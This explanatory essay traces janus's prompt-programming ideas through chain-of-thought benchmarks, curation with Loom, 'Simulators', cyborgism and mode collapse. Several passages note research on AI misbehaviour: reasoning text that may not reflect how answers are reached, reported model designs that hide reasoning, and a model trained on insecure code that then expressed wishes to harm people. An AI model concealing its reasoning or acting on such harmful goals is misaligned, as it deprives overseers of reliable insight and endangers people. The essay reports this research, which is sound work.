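| Text added before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---:|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | 72.2% |
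| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| Nothing | 17.7% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

The phrase roughly quadrupled the score here, although it had failed in both of janus's trials with a known answer. Two trials were too few to reveal even an effect this large, and janus had used an earlier model.

Because text-davinci-002 wasn't a base model, its scores are weaker evidence about the kind of model janus was writing about. But Kojima and colleagues also tested base models. "Let's think step by step" raised PaLM's score on MultiArith from 25.5% to 66.1%, and it also helped the largest version of the original GPT-3. It didn't help with commonsense questions, which may involve fewer steps that the model needs to write down.

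On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored only 33.8% when given eight solved examples without the working, far below the 78.7% it reached with one phrase and no examples. With eight examples that included the working, it scored 93.0%. A 0-shot prompt can thus beat examples that leave out the reasoning, but good examples of the reasoning worked best.

Kojima and colleagues credit Reynolds and McDonell with the splitting phrase and correctly point out that nobody had measured its effect. They also describe the phrase as specific to one task, which isn't quite fair, because Reynolds and McDonell call it generic and use it on both the function and the analogy.

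The basic idea is older than all of these papers: Wei and colleagues acknowledge that Ling and colleagues trained a model to solve math problems through written explanations in 2017. The 2020 dialogues of Robertson and KaryoKleptid needed no such training, and Reynolds and McDonell proposed that a fixed phrase could replace the person guiding the dialogue. Wei and colleagues made worked examples a standard technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, and Kojima and colleagues showed how much a phrase alone could help.

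### A bad prompt or a missing ability?

Someone who tested text-davinci-002 on MultiArith without an added phrase would have concluded that it could solve fewer than a fifth of the problems. The wording of the request for an answer can also matter. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same model scored 12.7% with a phrase tailored to the answer format and 54.3% with a plain "The answer is". Guessing would get about half right, so the lower score probably came from answers in the wrong form, and the higher score isn't good evidence of ability.

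These cases support Gwern's maxim that failed samples don't prove a lack of knowledge. Wei and colleagues likewise write that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

janus's method of tracking the correct answer's probability needs an adjustment when the model reasons first. If r stands for a piece of reasoning, then:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r)

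The sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write, so checking the answer's probability immediately after the prompt leaves out the reasoning's effect. To estimate the sum, a user would have to generate several pieces of reasoning, insert the concluding phrase after each, and average the probabilities of the correct answer.

Probabilities can also be evidence that a model can't do a task. Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. GPT-3 gave each answer a probability of almost exactly 50%, no matter how many examples the prompt contained. This is better evidence of inability than a run of wrong answers, because it shows that the examples weren't helping at all. Even so, GPT-3 might have succeeded if it had counted through the string in writing before answering.

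The maxim leaves no way to prove that a language model can't do something, but Gwern's own practice was less extreme. Gwern ruled out a short context, a bad prompt, problems with tokens and unlucky sampling before considering that the model might be unable to do it. An evaluator can likewise make the limited claim that a model failed on certain questions, with certain prompts, a given number of samples and room to reason. Someone with a better prompt can then prove the claim wrong.

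Searching for better prompts can also make a model look more capable than it is. If an evaluator tries dozens of prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, some of the improvement will be luck. Reynolds and McDonell recommend testing a metaprompt on a range of tasks and, ideally, on several models, because a model can stray from the task when it writes part of its own prompt.

### Models that reason without being asked

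By 2024, companies were training models specifically to reason in writing before they answer, so users no longer needed a phrase to prompt it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt in May 2026. A phrase like janus's can only draw out reasoning the model already tends to produce, while training can also reward the reasoning that leads to correct answers.

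The premise that a model gets one pass through its layers per token may also be going out of date. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports of a design that generally reuses some layers several times before producing each token. Critics fear this will hide more of the reasoning.

It is also unclear how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer. Wei and colleagues read the reasoning behind 50 correct answers from LaMDA, another Google model, and found it sound in all but two cases. But a model can write sound reasoning and give the right answer without having used that reasoning to reach it. In a more recent study, Weiyan Shi and colleagues removed half of the reasoning that models had written for math questions, and the models did almost as well as before. Shi warns that such text "may not be linked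 to the final output". The reasoning as a whole may still help, as the earlier experiments suggest, but a reader can't assume that any particular step made a difference.

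## Writing fictional worlds, and the path to "Simulators" and cyborgism

janus considered open-ended work the greatest use of a model like GPT-3. By this they meant writing fiction, coming up with ideas, and simulating places and people. Such work can still have strict requirements, since an imitation of a page of search results has to look like one.

They were impressed by how often GPT-3 wrote something worth keeping. Gwern estimated that a Markov chain might need millions of samples to yield a few coherent pages, whereas GPT-3 with a good prompt produced one good sample in three to five. That rate is too low for a program that has to be right the first time, but a writer can throw the bad samples away.

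As a demonstration, janus let GPT-3 continue the essay's praise of its writing, and printed several continuations without picking the best. One quotes a passage about "Bor, the son of Albor" from "The Last Question". Isaac Asimov wrote a story with that title, but Bor isn't in it. Fiction also suited GPT-3's weaknesses, because an invented quotation does no harm in a story, though it would be a serious fault in an encyclopedia article.

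### Starting a list with a story

According to janus, the hard part of getting ideas from GPT-3 is showing it what sort of ideas you want before you have any. They wanted names for surreal paintings, and gave the names to BigSleep, a program that generates images from text. A list of only one or two names tends to make GPT-3 repeat itself, so janus wrote a scene instead. The prompt describes a hall with infinitely many paintings, each more surreal and mysterious than the last. It names the first, "Persistence of Memory", mentions its melted clocks, and ends just before the name of the next.

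The open quotation mark makes GPT-3 very likely to write a title next, and the description of the hall makes an odd title likely. Once janus had a few good titles, they switched to a plain list under the heading "100 surreal and mysterious painting names". A user can then add the best new names to the list and generate more.

The published list includes "The Man Who Envied Cephalopods" and "Washerwoman of the Wind". It also includes the titles of two real works, Salvador Dalí's painting "The Great Masturbator" and Francisco Goya's etching "The Sleep of Reason Produces Monsters". Dalí also painted the melted clocks, so the prompt had probably made famous titles more likely. A story can get a list started, but it can mislead the model in the same ways as any other example.

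### Generate, curate, generate again

If GPT-3 writes a long text by itself, the quality falls. It usually continues at about the same quality as what came before, but occasionally it writes something nonsensical or brilliant, which becomes part of the document it is continuing. janus thinks the nonsense does more harm than the brilliance does good, so a long text needs curation, in which a person chooses among the continuations and corrects them as the text grows.

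Suppose, for illustration, that each new passage has a 10% chance of ruining the text. A text of twenty passages then has a 0.9²⁰ chance of surviving intact, or about 12%. If a curator chooses from three candidates each time, a step fails only when all three are ruinous, which happens once in a thousand steps. The chance of an intact text rises to 0.999²⁰, or about 98%.

This assumes that the errors are independent and that the curator always notices them. If the curator overlooks one ruinous passage in five, and picks at random among the candidates that look sound, only about 64% of texts avoid being ruined. Generating more candidates would barely raise that figure, so careful reading matters more here.

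Curation can also improve a text, a process janus calls bootstrapping. GPT-3 tends to match the quality of its prompt, so the first good page is the hardest to get. One way to get it is to write a prompt that gives a summary and a passage by Kurt Vonnegut, then announces another passage by Vonnegut and summarizes the story the user wants. Once GPT-3 has made a good start, the user can delete the real Vonnegut passage. The user can also start with their own mediocre draft, choose the best of three continuations every few sentences, and fix whatever they can, so that GPT-3 has a better text to continue each time.

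janus says this can raise the writing to "astronomical heights". They offer no ratings by readers, and no comparison with what the same person would have written alone, so it is hard to tell how much of the quality came from GPT-3.

### The virtual reality generator

In *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch defines a virtual reality generator as a function that takes the current state of an environment and produces possible next states. Its repertoire is the set of environments it can simulate. Deutsch thinks people will one day be able to build a universal generator, with every physically possible environment in its repertoire.

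janus calls language models a first approximation of such a generator, though they say the models fall well short of it. The text so far is the current state, and each continuation describes something that could happen next. GPT-3 could simulate a meeting of the French Academy of Sciences in 1823, for instance, and bring in people who might have attended, such as Pierre-Simon Laplace and Alexander von Humboldt. It could also simulate places that never existed if they had enough in common with places in its training text. janus hoped that games would use language models to write dialogue and work out the consequences of unusual actions. This would require a program to translate between text and the state of the game, which they considered a difficult problem.

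The comparison is weakest when it comes to state. A physics simulation stores the position of every object, but a page of text leaves most of them out. Reynolds and McDonell make the same comparison in nearly the same words in *Multiversal views on language models*, where they distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The first is interpretational multiplicity. For example, a story may leave open whether a mysterious mentor is good or evil, so different continuations can assume different answers. The second is dynamic multiplicity, which means that events can turn out in several ways even from the same underlying situation.

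Both are useful to a novelist, but not to a historian who wants to know what the Academy would really have discussed, because GPT-3 fills the gaps with whatever suits the text.

### Loom

A writer who sees one continuation at a time misses most of this variety. janus built a writing tool called Loom that shows many continuations of a text as a branching tree. The user can go back to any point in the tree and generate new branches. The essay lists six ways for a person and a model to share the writing. In some, the person mostly chooses between branches. In others, the person does much of the writing and uses the model to try out ideas and phrasing. janus designed Loom mainly for stories that keep several branches.

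Reynolds and McDonell describe a tool of this kind without naming it. One difficulty was deciding where to branch. Sometimes only one token makes sense, such as the second half of a word, and branching there would produce gibberish. Their solution, adaptive branching, is to draw different tokens until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, a token with a probability of 99% would normally give a single branch, while four tokens with 25% each would give four.

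Five people tested the tool and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages. Three of them reported a creative freedom they hadn't imagined before. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the group was tiny and nobody compared the tool with an ordinary editor. But when generating text was easy and changing it was hard, people let the model do nearly everything. Design flaws could also weaken their sense that the work was their own.

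### What "Simulators" keeps and adds

janus published "Simulators" on LessWrong in September 2022. They later wrote that its ideas had mostly formed two years earlier, and they trace them to the long sessions with GPT-3 that also taught them to write prompts. The two essays therefore have a documented common source, and several points from the first return in the second.

One is the idea that a prompt sets the state from which a simulation starts. janus writes that the importance of prompt programming is "obvious if you think of the prompt as specifying a configuration" that the model carries forward in time. janus also repeats the complaint about question-and-answer tests more strongly. Researchers had kept these tests from earlier work on models trained to give correct answers, but GPT-3's training rewarded realistic text, which includes realistic mistakes. janus adds that such tests don't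 measure what the model can do over many steps, when each output becomes part of the next input.

janus also repeats the warning about rationalization. Some people had suggested prompting a future model for an article from 2,000 years in the future that explains how to align AI. janus objects that a finished article presents ideas in a different order from the one in which a researcher would discover them. Asking for the conclusion too early may turn everything the model writes afterward into a defense of it. janus would rather have the model simulate the research.

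The main addition is the distinction between a simulator and a simulacrum. The simulator is the model as a general rule for continuing text, and a simulacrum is any character or process that appears in the text it produces. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws of physics that governed everything the student did. Another student under the same laws may pass. Similarly, a wrong answer from one character in GPT-3's text doesn't show that every character would get it wrong.

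janus also adds a claim about goals, the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, and can simulate them pursuing it well or badly, up to the limit of the model's own power. The argument starts from an older thesis that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If such agents are predictable, a good enough predictor can predict them all. It needn't share their goals, just as a novelist can write a murderer.

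In an online chat, Gwern said that long-time users come to see a GPT model as an agent that cares only about playing many roles. janus finds this description unnatural. An agent that cared about predicting text might try to make its future text easier to predict. But GPT-3 never generated text during training, so training never rewarded it for the consequences of what it wrote. janus concludes that GPT-3 roleplays without a roleplayer. They acknowledge that this assumes training produced a pure predictor, which nobody had established.

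A LessWrong reviewer objected that a model like GPT-4, GPT-3's successor, probably doesn't predict text by simulating whatever produced it. Suppose a document prints a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a password but practically impossible to reverse, followed by the password itself. The writer started with the password and computed the hash from it. A model sees the hash first, so it can't predict the password by retracing the writer's steps. The reviewer had also seen people conclude from "Simulators" that language models could never outperform humans, though models already had on some tasks.

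The reply was that the simulation consists of the text. Its state is the document so far, and the model supplies the rule for getting from one state to the next. This description doesn't imply anything about how the model computes that rule. The reviewer answered that one could describe almost any system this way, including AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. A defender pointed out that a model trained to predict is good at continuing a game in Magnus Carlsen's style when given twenty of his moves, which AlphaZero can't do.

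I find no better answer in the exchange than this last one, and it does rescue the frame as a guide to prompting.

 It gives no support to conclusions about what happens inside the network or about the limits of what a model can do.

### Curation as a research method

In *Cyborgism*, a February 2023 LessWrong post, NicholasKees and janus propose using curation to do research. Connor Leahy coined the term "cyborgism". NicholasKees conceived and wrote much of the post, while janus contributed background ideas and an appendix about their own use of GPT-3.

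The proposal is meant to speed up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, without building AI agents that pursue goals by themselves. A base model is a flawed research assistant because it drifts off topic, doesn't stick to a goal for long, and continues the same prompt in very different ways. NicholasKees suggests that a person direct the work and use the model for its varied outputs. Variation helps someone who keeps only the best of many outputs, while a company selling a chatbot has to worry about the worst ones. Loom is the post's main example of a suitable tool.

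janus's appendix documents how the method developed. In AI Dungeon they found that GPT-3's first continuation was usually far from its best, but each retry took about 15 seconds and the game couldn't store branches. They wrote a web app that ran many games at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. In one of the resulting stories, a character described a "Loom of Time", and janus steered another branch until it produced an operating manual for the device. After getting access to OpenAI's API, they built Loom. Their largest tree came to about 10,000 pages.

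By 2023 janus wrote little of the text themselves and steered mostly by selecting among the model's continuations. This can work because choosing one of eight continuations twenty times in a row selects one path from 8²⁰, or about a billion billion, though the curator can still choose only from what the model offers.

The evidence that this helps research is thin, and NicholasKees calls much of it anecdotal. janus writes that GPT-3 was too weak to be massively helpful to their alignment research directly. They valued it more for what they had learned about language models by using it.

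One commenter objected that the human would become the bottleneck, citing Amdahl's law. If a tool speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Even if the model's share took no time, the speedup could not exceed 1 / (1 − p). The commenter doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50%, which is the limit if a person still has to do two-thirds of the work. Someone replied in the thread that people should build tools to stay in the loop for as long as they can. They conceded that fully autonomous AI would eventually win, but held that nobody yet knew how far human-steered AI could go. Since this concedes most of the point about speed, the case for cyborgism has to rest largely on safety.

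### What assistant training changed

All these methods assume a base model, but it is hard to write a document whose natural continuation is, say, working code with exactly the features a user wants. Companies therefore trained their models further to act as assistants, which made them easier to use but often made their output less varied.

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus compared the original GPT-3 base model with the instruction-trained text-davinci-002. Asked "Are bugs real?", the base model gave many different replies, but text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, often giving each token a probability above 99%. Asked for a random number up to 100, the base model spread its probabilities fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97.

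Raising the temperature didn't bring the variety back. A token that is 990 times as likely as the next most likely token at a temperature of 1 is still about 138 times as likely at 1.4. At 1.9, janus got word salad, because the higher temperature had also raised the chances of thousands of nonsensical tokens. Editing the reply halfway through often failed too, since the model returned to almost the same ending. Choosing among eight continuations helps a curator very little when they all have the same content.

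Changing the context sometimes did help. When janus wrote the request for a random number as a Python session, text-davinci-002's numbers were more evenly distributed than the base model's. The advantage mostly disappeared when they put the same code into a chat.

janus at first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs of the kind people prefer. They later added a correction, having learned that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 that way. OpenAI had instead trained it on highly rated samples, according to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which reports a stronger collapse in this model than in RLHF models. Some RLHF models even gave more varied outputs than base models. The loss of variety in text-davinci-002 is clear, then, but janus's first explanation of it was wrong.

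Training on highly rated samples resembles curation, since people pick the outputs they like and the model continues from there. But training applies the same choices to every user's text, while a curator can choose differently for each text. *Cyborgism* warns that people will be tempted to take a similar step by recording a curator's decisions and training a model to make them.

Other writers have described the harm to fiction. *Generative AI mode collapse* mentions models that refuse to write poetry without rhymes. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) points out that the incoherent personalities of early models, though a problem in conversation, were useful for sampling literature from several perspectives.

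The idea of simulated characters has lasted better than the methods for using base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters when it is trained to predict text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is original, and they list janus's work from 2022 among the earlier discussions of it.

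Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. The model then also expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into a program unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is only following instructions. janus had told prompt writers to consider what sort of person would write a given text, and Marks and colleagues ask the same question about training data. The resemblance doesn't show that they got the idea from janus's essay.

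The same goes for an early way of turning a base model into an assistant. In 2021, Askell and colleagues used a prompt containing fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. In janus's terms, this would be a specification by demonstration, with the helpful character as a proxy. Developers now train that character into chat models, so a prompt usually addresses the Assistant and no longer has to establish who is writing. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behavior the character explains, and they leave open whether the model has goals beyond the character's.
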